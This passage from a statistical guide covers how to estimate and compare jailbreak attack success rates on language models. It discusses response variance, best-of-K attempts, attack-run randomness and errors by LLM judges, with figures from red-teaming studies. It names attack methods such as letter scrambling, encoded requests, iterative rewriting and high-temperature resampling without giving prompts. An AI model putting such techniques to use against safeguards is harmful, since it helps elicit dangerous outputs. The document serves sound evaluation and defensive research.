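Real responses are many words long, and choosing the most likely word at each step need not lead to the most likely outcome. The effect can therefore go the other way. In Larsen's study, full compliance was lowest (3.0%) at temperature 1. Larsen suggests that the models may have been less coherent at that setting rather than more robust. Miller accepts changing the temperature only to study the model at the new temperature. By that standard, greedy decoding suits a product that runs at temperature zero. For other products, the evaluator should use the deployed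 setting and average over responses.

### Response variance in comparisons of two models

Averaging over several responses per prompt helps more when comparing two models than when estimating one model's attack success rate. Testing both models on the same prompts cancels the prompt variance they share but none of the response variance, so response variance makes up a larger share of the remaining uncertainty.

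The next table continues the Beta example with two equally robust models tested on the same 159 prompts. The entries are standard errors of the difference in attack success rates, in percentage points. The correlation is between the two models' success probabilities on the same prompt.

| Correlation | 1 response per model | 10 responses per model | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.2 | 1.7 | 1.4 |
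| 0.5 | 3.1 | 1.3 | 1.0 |
| 0.8 | 3.0 | 1.1 | 0.6 |

With one response per prompt, pairing barely reduces the standard error, because random variation in the responses obscures most of the similarity between the models. With ten, pairing reduces it considerably. At a correlation of 0.8, the smallest difference the study can detect with 80% power falls from 8.3 points with one response to 3.1 with ten. Chang and colleagues found about that correlation for their separately pretrained models, but it is probably too high for two companies' chatbots.

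Wang found the same pattern in real data, where response variance typically exceeded prompt variance in paired comparisons. On MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, the standard error from the choice of problems was usually less than half the standard error from randomness in the answers. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, an unpaired comparison of single answers needed a gap of about 11 points for significance. Either pairing or averaging reduced this to 8 points, and using both reduced it to between 2 and 4.

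Like Wang's rule of thumb, this finding rests only on tests of correctness. It also depends on temperature. Wang reports it for temperatures between 0.7 and 1, and gives CRUXEval at 0.2 as a counterexample. Wang attributes the result to today's models performing similarly on individual questions because their training data and methods are similar. But safety training may differ more between companies than training in mathematics does.

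Feng and colleagues' fits give some indirect evidence that response variance can exceed prompt variance when two models are compared on the same jailbreak prompts. If the models have equal variances, pairing divides the ratio of response to prompt variance by 1 minus the correlation between their per-prompt success rates. With the median fitted ratio of 3.6, response variance would be larger even if the correlation were zero. With the lowest ratio, 0.6, it would be larger if the correlation were above 0.4.

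The McNemar test does not apply when each prompt has several responses, because the outcome for each prompt is the share of attacks that succeeded instead of a single success or failure. The analyst can subtract one model's share from the other's on each prompt and use the paired standard error of these differences, or its clustered version if the prompts come in groups.

Averaging also makes very small differences significant. Wang gives the example of one model that answers each question correctly 60% of the time and another that does so 61% of the time. With enough responses, this difference becomes significant on as few as 100 questions, so the evaluator still has to decide whether a one-point difference matters.

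### Dividing a fixed budget

Suppose that a new prompt costs c₁, including the work of writing and checking it, and that each response costs c₂ to generate and judge. Zhou and colleagues show that the most precise estimate for a given budget comes from

K = √( (response variance / prompt variance) × (c₁ / c₂) )

If new prompts are freely available, the evaluator should collect one response to each of as many prompts as possible. In the Beta example, one response to each of 1,590 prompts gives a standard error of 0.7 points, compared with 1.2 points for ten responses to each of 159 prompts. *Language Model Maps for Prompt-Response Distributions via Log-Likelihood Vectors* (2026) reaches the same conclusion for a different statistic.

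New prompts usually cost money because someone has to write them and check that models should refuse them. If a prompt costs as much as 20 responses, the formula gives about nine responses per prompt for a single ASR. For a comparison, the analyst uses the variances of the difference and sets c₂ to the cost of one response from each model. With a correlation of 0.8, the best number is about 15 responses per prompt from each model.

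These numbers need not be exact. In Zhou and colleagues' data, five responses per problem were optimal if a problem cost about 88 times as much as a response. Staying at five would widen the interval by only 1.3% if problems actually cost ten times as much as assumed, and by 9% if they cost a tenth as much. A pilot run with two or three responses per problem was enough to estimate the variances, but when attacks rarely succeed, a pilot of that size may contain too few successes to be useful.

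Most evaluators work with a published prompt set and cannot add to it, so they should use every prompt before repeating any. Messing tested this on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, where asking each question three times produced errors 1.6 to 2.4 times as large as those from a plan that covered more questions first. Once every prompt has been used, setting K to about five times the ratio of response variance to prompt variance brings the standard error within 10% of its minimum. For a single ASR in the Beta example, that is 22 responses per prompt.

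An evaluator can collect more responses to some prompts than to others. *Position* (2025), a paper on the theory behind AI evaluations, describes a two-step method called Neyman allocation. The evaluator first collects a few responses to every prompt, then distributes the rest in proportion to the standard deviation of each prompt's outcomes. A prompt with a success rate of 50% would get five times as many responses as one with a rate of 1%. In the Beta example, a perfect allocation would cut the contribution of response variance by a third and leave the contribution of prompt variance unchanged.

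With real data the gain is smaller, because the evaluator must estimate the standard deviations. If a prompt has no successes in the first step, its estimated standard deviation is zero and it gets no further responses, even if the attack works on it one time in ten. Giving every prompt a minimum number of further responses avoids this. The final ASR must be the average of the per-prompt success rates, since a pooled count would give extra weight to the prompts with the most responses.

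Cheng, Du and colleagues developed another method for dividing a budget between tasks and repeated runs in *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation* (2026). On LiveCodeBench, a coding test, it gave narrower intervals on average than uniform random sampling for 15 of 16 model configurations. The median reduction in width was 30.6%, and both methods used 1,100 outputs per configuration. A similar gain for jailbreaks is plausible but untested, and low success rates would make it harder to tell early which prompts need more responses.

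## Random attacks and success counted over many attempts

A random search may find a strong attack on one run and only a weak one on the next. One of two equally robust models can therefore have a lower ASR just because the search against it happened to find weaker attacks. The number of attempts allowed per prompt can also change which model looks more robust.

### Fixed attack texts and fresh searches

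A laboratory can prepare one list of attack texts and send it to every model. An unusually strong text then tends to raise the attack success rates of both models being compared, and this shared luck cancels in a paired comparison, just as the shared difficulty of the prompts does. The McNemar test and the paired standard error apply without changes. The list has to be neutral, because if the laboratory found the texts by searching against model A, model B will look more robust even if a fresh search against B would break it just as easily.

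Alternatively, the laboratory can run a new search against each model, as a determined attacker would. Chance then affects the searches against A and B separately, and pairing results by prompt cannot remove this variation. Using the same random seed for both helps little, because the searches diverge once the models respond differently.

If an attack runs a separate search for each prompt, a lucky search affects only that prompt. The ordinary paired standard error already accounts for this randomness, as it does for randomness in sampled responses. But some attacks search for a single text and use it with every request, or train one attacker model to write all the texts. A lucky search then raises the success rate on all prompts at once, and the standard error does not account for this because it is calculated from the variation between prompts.

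### What a single run leaves unknown

Suppose the laboratory runs the whole attack R times against a model, each time with a new seed, the same n prompts and one response per prompt. If runs and prompts are both random samples, the variance of the average ASR is

Var(ASR) = run variance / R + (prompt variance + residual variance / R) / n

- The run variance measures how much the ASR over all possible prompts changes from one run to the next.
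- The prompt variance measures how much prompts differ in their success probability, averaged over all possible runs.
- The residual variance is the luck of one prompt in one run, including its own search and the sampled response.

Adding prompts or sampling more responses to the same attack texts does not reduce the run variance. The analyst cannot estimate this variance from a single run.

In the running example, the difference is 10 points, and the paired standard error is 3.6 points if 18 prompts succeed against both models. Suppose the attack finds one text per model, and each model's ASR has a standard deviation of 5 points between searches. The true standard error of the difference is √(3.6² + 5² + 5²) = 7.9 points, and the p-value is about 0.21. Even with unlimited prompts, the standard error would be 7.1 points. With the original 100 prompts, five runs against each model would reduce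 the standard error to 4.8 points or less.

The analyst can compute a standard error that includes the run variance as follows:

1. Run the whole attack R times against each model, with new seeds.
2. Compute the ASR of each run. For each model, divide the variance of these rates by R.
3. Average each prompt's outcomes over the runs and compute the paired standard error from the differences between the models.
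4. Square that standard error, add the two figures from step 2, and take the square root.

The result is slightly too large on average, because steps 2 and 3 both include the residual variance. A bigger problem is that a few runs give a poor estimate of the run variance. If the rates follow a normal distribution, the 95% interval for their standard deviation is about 0.5 to 6 times the estimate with three runs, and 0.6 to 2.9 times with five.

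Direct measurements of attack-run variance are rare. Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) ran four attacks with five seeds each against open models of 1 to 70 billion parameters. The ASR varied by at most 20 points between seeds for most configurations, and by 50 points for one. But they attribute part of this spread to a set of only ten prompts. (An appendix gives 1,000 prompts, but JBB-Behaviors, the source, has only 100 harmful ones.)

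Luck on individual prompts can produce spreads of this size. If an attack had a 90% chance of success on each of ten prompts, the highest and lowest of five runs would differ by about 20 percentage points on average. If it had a 50% chance, they would differ by 50 points or more about a quarter of the time. So the results do not show that luck is shared across the prompts in a run. Ten prompts are also too few to support the paper's view that seeds don't matter for ranking attacks. Its advice to average over at least three seeds when estimating an ASR is sensible, though three runs are too few to estimate the variance between runs.

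### Success in at least one of K attempts

If an attack succeeds on a prompt with probability p at each attempt, and the attempts are independent, the probability of at least one success in K attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^K

If each independent attempt on a prompt has a probability p = 1% of success, the probability that at least one of K attempts succeeds is 1% for K = 1, 60% for K = 90 and 98% for K = 400. ASR@K is the average of this probability over the prompts.

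Applying the formula to the average success probability gives the wrong answer when prompts differ. For example, two hypothetical models, C and D, both have an ASR@1 of 9.1%. Model C's success probabilities vary widely across prompts, following the Beta(0.4, 4) distribution from the previous section. Model D's follow a Beta(4, 40) distribution, and most are within about four percentage points of the average.

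| Attempts per prompt | ASR@K for C | ASR@K for D |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.1% | 9.1% |
| 10 | 40.7% | 57.9% |
| 100 | 73.6% | 99.3% |
| 1,000 | 89.4% | over 99.9% |

Applying the formula to the average would give 99.99% at 100 attempts for both models, which is nearly right for D but 26 points too high for C. The models look equally robust after one attempt, but after 100 the attack still fails on about a quarter of the prompts against C and on fewer than 1% against D.

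The order of two models can even reverse as the number of attempts grows. Feng and colleagues tested an attack that randomly scrambles the letters of a request. Their fitted distributions imply an ASR@1 of 5.4% for Llama 3.1 8B and 14.7% for GPT-4.1-mini, as scored by one of their two judges. At 1,000 attempts, the measured rates were 97.6% for Llama and 92.6% for GPT-4.1-mini. The fitted curves cross at about 50 attempts, so Llama is more robust only against attackers who make fewer attempts than that.

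A stricter criterion has the opposite effect. Monteuuis and colleagues count a prompt only if all K attempts succeed, which has probability p^K when the attempts are independent. With two attempts, the rate is 2.4% for C and 1.0% for D, so C looks less robust. ASR@K is better suited to an attacker who needs only one harmful answer, while the stricter criterion measures how reliable an attack is.

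#### The uncertainty of ASR@K

After K attempts on each prompt, an evaluator records one success or failure for that prompt, so Wilson's interval and the McNemar test work for ASR@K as they do for ASR@1, provided that the prompts are independent. For C with 159 prompts, the standard error of ASR@100 is 3.5 points. Repeating the 100 attempts any number of times could reduce it only to 2.9 points, because most of the uncertainty at this budget comes from the choice of prompts.

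If the evaluator makes m attempts per prompt and m is larger than K, a formula from research on code generation uses them all. For a prompt with x successes, it gives

1 − (number of ways to choose K of the m − x failures) / (number of ways to choose K of the m attempts)

Each prompt's value is the share of all possible batches of K of its attempts that contain at least one success. With 2 successes in 100 attempts and K = 10, this share is 19.1%. The ASR@K is the average of these values over the n prompts, and its standard error is their standard deviation divided by √n.

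The formula does not work when K is larger than m. A common shortcut is to substitute the observed share x/m for p in 1 − (1 − p)^K, but this treats every prompt without a success as unbreakable. For C, about 26% of prompts have no success in 100 attempts, so the shortcut predicts an ASR@1000 of about 74% instead of 89%.

### Best of 392 responses against one

Chouldechova and colleagues found a published comparison in which K differed greatly between the two methods. Huang and colleagues had reported a success rate of 89% for their own method on Llama 2 13B Chat and 31% for an established rival. Their method left the request unchanged and varied how the model sampled its words. It generated eight responses at each of 49 settings, and a scoring model picked the best of the 392. The rival method searched for an attack text over 500 steps and sampled one response to the final text.

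Even an attack with a 1% chance of success per attempt is nearly certain to succeed at least once in 392 attempts, so the reported gap does not establish that the new method is more effective. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest a fairer comparison that would also score the rival method on the best of 392 texts from its search.

They then tested whether the sampling settings mattered. They took 49 responses to each of 100 prompts under each of the original settings and at two higher temperatures. The one-attempt rate (ASR@1) stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures, while the best-of-49 rate climbed as the temperature rose. Higher temperatures lowered the success probability of many prompts but raised others from practically zero to slightly above it. These changes largely cancel in ASR@1, but the small increases greatly raise the chance of at least one success in 49 attempts. A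 model's default temperature can therefore affect ASR@K even if it has no effect on ASR@1.

In a further experiment, they sent 160 unmodified requests to Llama 2 7B Chat 50 times each at a temperature of 2.0. For 83% of the requests, the judge marked at least one response as a success. The best of 17 published jailbreaks had reached 88% on this model with about 50 attempts, and most of the others were below 60%. The two studies used different judges, so the figures are only roughly comparable. Still, an attack evaluated over K attempts should have to outperform K plain repetitions of the request.

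Nguyen and colleagues found a similar effect at an ordinary temperature of 0.8. With one response to each of 50 unmodified requests, their language-model judge recorded no successes against Llama 2 7B. With 100 responses per request, it recorded a success on 50% of the requests, and an informal manual review gave a figure of about 42%. The 0% and 50% results are compatible. If every request had a 0.7% chance of success per response, about half would succeed within 100 attempts, but a test with one response to each of 50 requests would record no successes 70% of the time. Some of the increase may come from the judge's false positives, which also accumulate over attempts.

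### Predicting ASR@1000 from 100 attempts

Measuring ASR@1000 on 159 prompts takes 159,000 responses. Feng and colleagues developed a method called SABER to predict it from fewer. The method makes two assumptions:

- The success probabilities of the prompts follow a Beta(α, β) distribution.
- For a given prompt, every attempt is independent and has the same probability of success.

The evaluator makes m attempts per prompt and records the number of successes, x. A program then finds the α and β that make the observed counts most probable, by maximizing the log-likelihood

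Σ over prompts of log[ B(α + x, β + m − x) / B(α, β) ]

Here B is the beta function, B(a, b) = Γ(a)Γ(b)/Γ(a + b), and Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to non-whole numbers. This is the beta-binomial model used earlier for clusters, with each prompt as a cluster of attempts. It is better than fitting a Beta distribution to the observed shares x/m because it accounts for the randomness in each share.

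For large K, the fitted distribution implies a simple scaling law:

ASR@K ≈ 1 − (Γ(α + β)/Γ(β)) × K^(−α)

The share of prompts that still resist after K attempts thus shrinks in proportion to K^(−α). If α = 0.4, as for model C, ten times as many attempts cut this share to about 40% of its previous value. A larger α means the ASR grows faster. The paper states the opposite at one point, contradicting its own formula. When β is large, the law is inaccurate at moderate K. For model D, it gives an ASR of 97.0% at 100 attempts instead of the correct 99.3%. Replacing K with K + β + (α − 1)/2 corrects this.

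The version that performed best starts from the measured ASR@m and uses only α from the fit:

ASR@K ≈ 1 − (1 − ASR@m) × (m/K)^α

#### How accurate the predictions were

Feng and colleagues used their 10,000 attempts per prompt to get accurate values of ASR@1000 for all 12 combinations of attack, model and judge. They then predicted these values from random samples of 100 attempts per prompt. Their predictions were off by an average of 1.66 points, compared with 12.04 for the shortcut that uses observed shares.

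The average error overstates the method's accuracy, since five of the 12 true rates were above 98% and left little room for error. For the other seven, the average error was 2.3 points and the largest was 6.1. The method underestimated the ASR in nine of the 12 cases, which makes models look safer than they are.

Errors of this size can create a false difference between models. Under the letter-scrambling attack and the study's other judge, the true ASR@1000 was 88.6% for GPT-4.1-mini and 88.0% for Llama 3.1 8B. The predictions were 82.5% and 88.9%, so an evaluator would have wrongly concluded that GPT-4.1-mini was about six points more robust.

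The method can also estimate how many attempts an attacker needs to reach a given ASR. In three cases with a target of 95%, the true numbers were 484, 320 and 223, and the predictions from 200 attempts per prompt were about 466, 382 and 197. The number of attempts needed can still separate models when their ASR@1000 is close to 100%.

#### Why the interval is too narrow

For a 95% interval, the method takes α plus or minus 1.96 standard errors and puts both ends into the last formula. This treats ASR@m as known exactly. For model C, with 159 prompts and 100 attempts each, the standard error of α is about 0.05, and the interval for ASR@1000 is about 87% to 91.5%. But ASR@100 has a standard error of 3.5 points, and including it roughly doubles the width of the interval for a claim about new prompts. Resampling whole prompts with the bootstrap and refitting each time would include both sources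 of error.

Intervals of this kind do not account for a wrong choice of distribution, and the Beta distribution failed to fit some of the 12 combinations. The Beta distribution also implies that the ASR approaches 100% as attempts increase, because it assumes every prompt has some chance of success. Feng and colleagues describe an extension in which a share π of prompts is unbreakable, so the ASR levels off at 1 − π. But 100 attempts can hardly distinguish an unbreakable prompt from one with a 0.01% chance per attempt, which would show no success 99% of the time. Predictions for K far beyond m therefore depend on an assumption about unbreakable prompts that can barely be tested with the data.

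### When attempts are not independent

Each of the 10,000 attempts used a freshly generated attack text, and the samples were drawn from those attempts at random. This design guaranteed independence, so the 1.66-point error is no evidence for the independence assumption. Attempts in other studies can depend on one another in several ways.

Repeated attempts may use the same attack text. Suppose half of a search's runs produce a text that works 20% of the time, and the other half produce one that never works. The average success probability is then 10%. Ten attempts succeed at least once 65% of the time if each uses a text from a new run, but only 45% of the time if they all use the same text. Applying 1 − (1 − p)^K with p as the average over runs would therefore overestimate the success of an attacker who uses one text.

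Other attacks use the model's refusals to improve the next attempt, so the success probability rises. Readers can check for this in published rates, because independent attempts with constant probabilities cannot raise ASR@K above 1 − (1 − ASR@1)^K, however much the prompts differ.

*Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (Maple, Kumar and Tapwal, 2026) reports success rates for three versions of an attack that rewrites its text after each failure, with up to three rounds. The limit in the last column of the table below comes from the one-round rate.

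| Version, against Mistral-7B | One round | Three rounds | Limit if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19% | 53% | 47% |
| 2 | 17% | 55% | 43% |
| 3 | 24% | 69% | 56% |

All three versions exceeded the limit, as expected if the attack learns from its failures. But with 100 prompts, chance could explain any one of these excesses. Against a smaller model, Qwen3-0.6B, only one version exceeded the limit, by 2.5 points, so the evidence is only suggestive.

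An evaluator with the full record of attempts can test independence more directly. Each prompt's success rate should be the same in early and late attempts, and its number of successes per run should vary no more than a binomial distribution predicts. The test requires an attack that continues after its first success, because stopping early removes the later attempts on the easiest prompts.

Attempts can also become dependent in a way that favors the model in deployment, because, as Beyer and colleagues point out, a provider could notice and filter a large number of very similar requests. If attempts are dependent for any of these reasons, the evaluator should run complete batches of K attempts and count the prompts that succeed. Wilson's interval and the McNemar test don't require independence between attempts on the same prompt.

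### How far the settings move the rate

Beyer and colleagues ran one attack on Llama 3.1 8B with several implementations that a careful researcher might choose. The implementations differed in the template that formats the conversation, the characters the search could use and the model's numerical precision. The ASR ranged from 71% to 85%. Without a system message (the standing instructions that precede a conversation), the ASR was 47%. In a separate test on an older model, a mistake in handling blank spaces reduced the ASR by 28%.

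The number of attempts and searches can matter even more. Nguyen and colleagues compared two attacks on Vicuna-7B using 50 requests. One attack placed the request in a fictional story and got one response. The other reworded the request in five parallel searches of up to five rounds each. The story attack had an ASR of 32% and the rewording attack 64%. When each could produce at most five responses, with a single search for the rewording attack, the story attack had an ASR of 66% and the rewording attack 16%.

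Sampling 50 requests cannot explain shifts as large as 34 and 48 points. The change in the number of searches could explain most of the drop for the rewording attack, because five independent searches that each succeed 16% of the time would have a combined success rate of at most 58%. But the experiment changed the number of responses and the number of searches at the same time, so it cannot separate their effects. Nguyen and colleagues also did not repeat the complete runs, and the 100 responses per request in their other experiment cannot replace those repetitions.

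Maple and colleagues propose that studies report the whole distribution of rates over an attack's settings. Their summary has four parts: the best rate, the mean rate, the gap between them as a share of the best rate, and the share of prompts on which at least one setting succeeds (the union). They used 100 HarmBench prompts:

| Attack and model | Settings | Best | Mean | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
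| Rewriting after failures, Mistral-7B | 9 | 69% | 39.7% | 88% |
| Rewriting after failures, Qwen3-0.6B | 9 | 75% | 51.6% | 93% |
| Encoded requests, Mistral-7B | 36 | 81% | 15.9% | 100% |
| Encoded requests, Qwen3-0.6B | 36 | 52% | 7.1% | 85% |

The results for each setting are worth publishing, but summaries of them can mislead. The mean depends on which settings the researchers include, and adding useless ones lowers it. The best rate is biased upward if the researchers choose the setting and report its rate on the same prompts. The union reflects extra attempts as well as the variety of settings. For the encoded requests, each setting got one response per prompt, so the union of 36 settings is also a best-of-36 rate. Comparing it with 36 attempts per prompt at the best setting would show how much of the increase comes from variety.

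In these data, the ranking of the two models depends more on the attack than on which rate is used. On all three rates, Qwen is more vulnerable than Mistral to rewriting but less vulnerable to encoded requests.

Whether such variation is random error depends on the claim:

| What changes | Status | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Search seed, sampled response | Random error | Repeat and average |
| Number of attempts or parallel searches | Change of target quantity | Use the same numbers for both models and report several budgets |
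| System message, temperature | Change of target quantity | Use the deployed settings |
| The attack's own settings | Change of target quantity, unless the claim averages over a stated range | Choose the settings or the range in advance |
| Template, permitted characters, numerical precision | Random error only if the claim covers any competent implementation | Use equivalent implementations and describe them |
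| Programming mistakes | Bias | Correct them, since averaging does not help |

Implementation matters most when the rates for two models come from different papers. In Beyer and colleagues' test, the success rates of the five implementations with a system message have a standard deviation of about 5 points, some of which may be due to chance in the attack's search. If each paper's choices were a random draw from a similar range, they would add a standard error of nearly 8 points to the difference between the models. Implementation alone could then produce a gap of up to about 15 points, however many prompts each paper used.

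## Errors made by the judge

A confidence interval computed from a judge's verdicts estimates the rate at which the judge records successes, which usually differs from the attack's true success rate if the judge makes mistakes. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, simulated a judge that recognizes 90% of positive cases and 70% of negative ones. With 1,000 responses per dataset, the ordinary 95% interval almost never contained the true rate, except at the few true rates where the two kinds of error nearly cancel.

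### From the true rate to the measured rate

Two numbers describe a judge's errors:

- The true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of real successes that the judge records as successes. The rest are false negatives.
- The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of real failures that the judge records as successes.

If t is the attack's true success rate, real successes make up a share t of the responses and real failures a share 1 − t. On average, then,

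measured rate = TPR × t + FPR × (1 − t)

If a judge has a TPR of 75.3% and an FPR of 4.6%, a true attack success rate of 50% gives a measured rate of 40%, because the judge misses more successes than it falsely records. A true rate of 1% gives a measured rate of 5.3%, and about six in seven of the recorded successes are false. The two kinds of error cancel only at a true rate of about 16%.

Chouldechova and colleagues use this formula to show how a judge's errors can make two equally vulnerable models appear different. In their example, both models have a true rate of 50%, and the judge classifies 80% of each model's responses correctly. If the judge's TPR and FPR are 76% and 16% for the first model but 90% and 30% for the second, the measured rates are 46% and 60%.

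More prompts make the false difference look more convincing. With separate samples of 50 prompts per model, an ordinary test would show a significant difference at the 5% level 29% of the time. This rises to 52% with 100 prompts per model and 98% with 400.

If the TPR and FPR are the same for both models, the judge cannot create a difference where none exists. Subtracting one model's equation from the other's gives

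measured difference = (TPR − FPR) × true difference

With the first judge above, a real gap of 10 points appears as a gap of 7.1. The McNemar test is still a valid test of whether the models are equally robust, but it loses power. Kaplan similarly argues that when a model is compared before and after further training, the judge's biases cancel if they are the same both times. Equal biases are more plausible for two versions of one model than for two companies' models, which may phrase refusals differently.

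### How much the error rates vary

*How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) compared judges with human majority votes on 596 responses from HarmBench's validation data. A classifier trained for the task found 97.4% of the real successes, but 16.5% of the successes it recorded were false. Three general chat models used as judges found between 6% and 65% of the real successes, so the same responses could yield very different attack success rates depending on the judge.

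Beyer and colleagues compared the HarmBench classifier with a smaller judge from StrongREJECT on 5,269,564 responses. They ran 10 attacks on 25 models, using the 300 HarmBench requests that do not concern copyright. The StrongREJECT judge generally gave lower ASRs, as they expected from its stricter definition of success. The gap between the judges varied by up to 24% across models and 25% across attacks, which affects comparisons more than a constant gap would. It differed clearly even among four models derived from the same Mistral 7B model. At least one judge must be wrong wherever the two disagree, but the study had no human labels to determine which. In a published comparison of OpenAI's o1 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, most of the gap between the models disappeared under human labels.

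Changing the judge can also reverse the order of two models' attack success rates. Chouldechova and colleagues cite tests by Andriushchenko and colleagues in which a rule-based judge gave rates of 24% for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while a ChatGPT judge gave 64% and 36%. They also cite a case in which two judges often mistook a safe behavior peculiar to Claude 2.1 for harm, an error that was rare with other models.

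*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports that judges perform little better than chance on responses to attacks, based on 6,642 human labels for four open models. In a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses, the HarmBench judge's accuracy on unmodified requests was 45% for Llama 3.1 8B and 58% for Gemma 27B. However, people labeled only responses that the StrongREJECT judge had flagged as harmful, and they agreed with the flag in only 1,437 cases (22%). (The paper swaps the percentages for harmful and harmless responses.) This selection leaves out the plain refusals that judges classify easily, so accuracy on all responses is probably much higher. Voting among several judges does not reliably fix the errors, because on some requests the judges agreed almost unanimously and were consistently wrong.

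The most useful published figures come from Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, the full report behind FAR.AI's ranking by cost. Their judge used GPT-5.4-mini to score compliance, relevance and harmful content, and it recorded a success only if all three scores were high enough. Five members of FAR.AI's red team labeled 600 responses to check it. The table gives the error rates with 95% Wilson intervals:

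| Model | False positives | Rate | False negatives | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0 of 100 | 0% (0 to 3.7%) | No real successes | – |
| GPT-5.5 | 2 of 100 | 2.0% (0.6 to 7.0%) | No real successes | – |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4 of 87 | 4.6% (1.8 to 11.2%) | 21 of 85 | 24.7% (16.8 to 34.8%) |
| Grok 4.3 | 2 of 67 | 3.0% (0.8 to 10.2%) | 37 of 161 | 23.0% (17.2 to 30.1%) |

Timm and colleagues conclude that these errors do not affect relative comparisons between models. Random search found 63 universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and the conclusion is reasonable for differences that large. It would not be safe for a gap of a few percentage points. The measured false-negative rates for Gemini and Grok are close, but the labels are compatible with a true difference of more than 10 percentage points. The labels provide no information about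 false negatives for Claude and GPT.

The estimates of the judge's error rates may also be slightly too low. After the first round of labeling, reviewers re-examined only the 84 responses where the judge disagreed with the human label, and they changed 18 of those labels in the judge's favor. They therefore missed any case where the judge and the human had made the same mistake.

### Correcting the measured rate

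Solving the formula for the true rate gives

t = (measured rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for disease screening, and Lee and colleagues apply it to language-model judges. With Gemini's error rates, a measured attack success rate of 20% becomes (20 − 4.6)/(75.3 − 4.6), or about 21.8%. If the measured rate is below the FPR, the corrected rate is negative and the analyst reports zero.

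The rate barely changes in this example, but its uncertainty grows. Dividing by 0.707 multiplies the standard error by 1.41, an increase of about 40%, even if the analyst knows the error rates exactly. In practice they come from a human-checked sample and have their own uncertainty. Write p for the measured rate, n for the number of prompts, m₀ for the number of real failures in the human-checked sample and m₁ for the number of real successes. The full standard error is

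SE = √( p(1 − p)/n + (1 − t)² × FPR(1 − FPR)/m₀ + t² × TPR(1 − TPR)/m₁ ) / (TPR − FPR)

The first term comes from the main sample and the other two from the human-checked one. For a measured 20% and the 172 labels for Gemini, the standard errors in percentage points are:

| Prompts | No correction | Corrected, error rates known | Corrected, error rates estimated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.0 | 5.7 | 6.3 |
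| 400 | 2.0 | 2.8 | 4.0 |
| 1,600 | 1.0 | 1.4 | 3.2 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 0 | 2.9 |

Lee and colleagues turn this into an interval after adding a few artificial successes and failures to each count, much as Agresti and Coull do in their shortcut. For 20 recorded successes in 100, their interval runs from about 10% to 35%, compared with 13% to 29% for Wilson's. In their simulation, their interval contained the true rate close to 95% of the time.

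#### Why each model needs its own labels

It is tempting to label one model's responses and use the resulting error rates for every model. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows that this can make a comparison worse than no correction at all, because any mismatch in the error rates gets divided by TPR − FPR. Fiedler tested this on biology exam questions with known answers, where Gemma 3 12B truly scored 4.8 points higher than Qwen 2.5 7B:

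| Method | Estimated lead for Gemma, points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Raw verdicts | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Formula, shared labels | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Formula, separate labels | −0.2 | −63.5 to 52.8 |
| PPI++, separate labels | 14.9 | 5.9 to 23.7 |

This judge, Mistral Large, was nearly useless on Gemma's answers, where its TPR was only 9 percentage points above its FPR. Sharing labels also failed on mathematics questions, although the judge was better there and its measured quality did not differ significantly between the models. The models were practically tied on these questions, but the shared correction put Qwen 8.9 points ahead, with an interval that excluded zero. The similar error rates for Gemini and Grok are therefore not enough to justify pooling their labels.

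PPI++, a form of prediction-powered inference, starts from the human labels and uses the judge only to refine them:

estimate = human rate in the labeled sample + λ × (judge's rate on all responses − judge's rate in the labeled sample)

The analyst chooses the weight λ to minimize the variance. If the judge is useless, λ is close to zero and the estimate relies almost entirely on the human labels. Fiedler found this method the most reliable of those tested, though it too overstated Gemma's lead in biology. Lee and colleagues object that such methods are biased when the labeled sample has a different true rate from the responses under study. Labeling a random sample of the model's own responses from the same run avoids this problem.

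### How many human labels a comparison needs

The next table gives the smallest difference, in percentage points, that a study could detect between two models with 80% power. It assumes true rates near 22%, the judge's error rates for Gemini, and a separate random sample of labeled responses for each model. It also assumes unlimited judged responses, so a real study would do somewhat worse with either method that uses the judge.

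| Labels per model | Human labels alone | Formula | PPI++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 16.3 | 15.3 | 11.2 |
| 200 | 11.6 | 10.8 | 7.9 |
| 400 | 8.2 | 7.7 | 5.6 |
| 1,000 | 5.2 | 4.8 | 3.5 |

Beyer and colleagues recommend checking about 100 responses by hand for each new attack or defense. That is enough to expose a judge that fails badly, but too few to correct a comparison between models for the judge's errors. Detecting a 10-point difference takes about 125 human labels per model with PPI++, which also uses the judge's labels, and about 270 without them.

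For many jailbreak studies, the best solution is for people to label every response. Two models and 100 prompts produce only 200 responses, and the McNemar test can then use the human verdicts directly. The case for human labeling is strongest when ASRs are low. Lee and colleagues compare a judge that is corrected with human labels and given unlimited responses against the same number of human labels used alone. If the judge is equally accurate on successes and failures, it must be right at least 85% of the time to be more precise than the labels alone, even at a true rate of 50%. If it is right 95% of the time, the labels alone are still more precise when the true rate is below about 6%. People also make labeling errors, and Timm and colleagues had two people label a fifth of their sample to measure agreement.

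If a run is too large to label completely and the judge recorded few successes, people can check all of those and a random sample of the recorded failures. The analyst then needs a different formula:

t = p × (share of recorded successes that are real) + (1 − p) × (share of recorded failures that are really successes)

Choosing responses for human review by the judge's verdict distorts the measured TPR and FPR, so the analyst should not use them in the earlier correction. This affects the figures for Gemini and Grok, because Timm and colleagues balanced that part of their sample between recorded successes and recorded failures. For Gemini, people confirmed 64 of 68 recorded successes and found 21 missed successes among 104 recorded failures. If the judge recorded a 20% ASR on similar responses, these shares would imply a true rate of about 35%, whereas the earlier correction would give 21.8%.

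### False successes over many attempts

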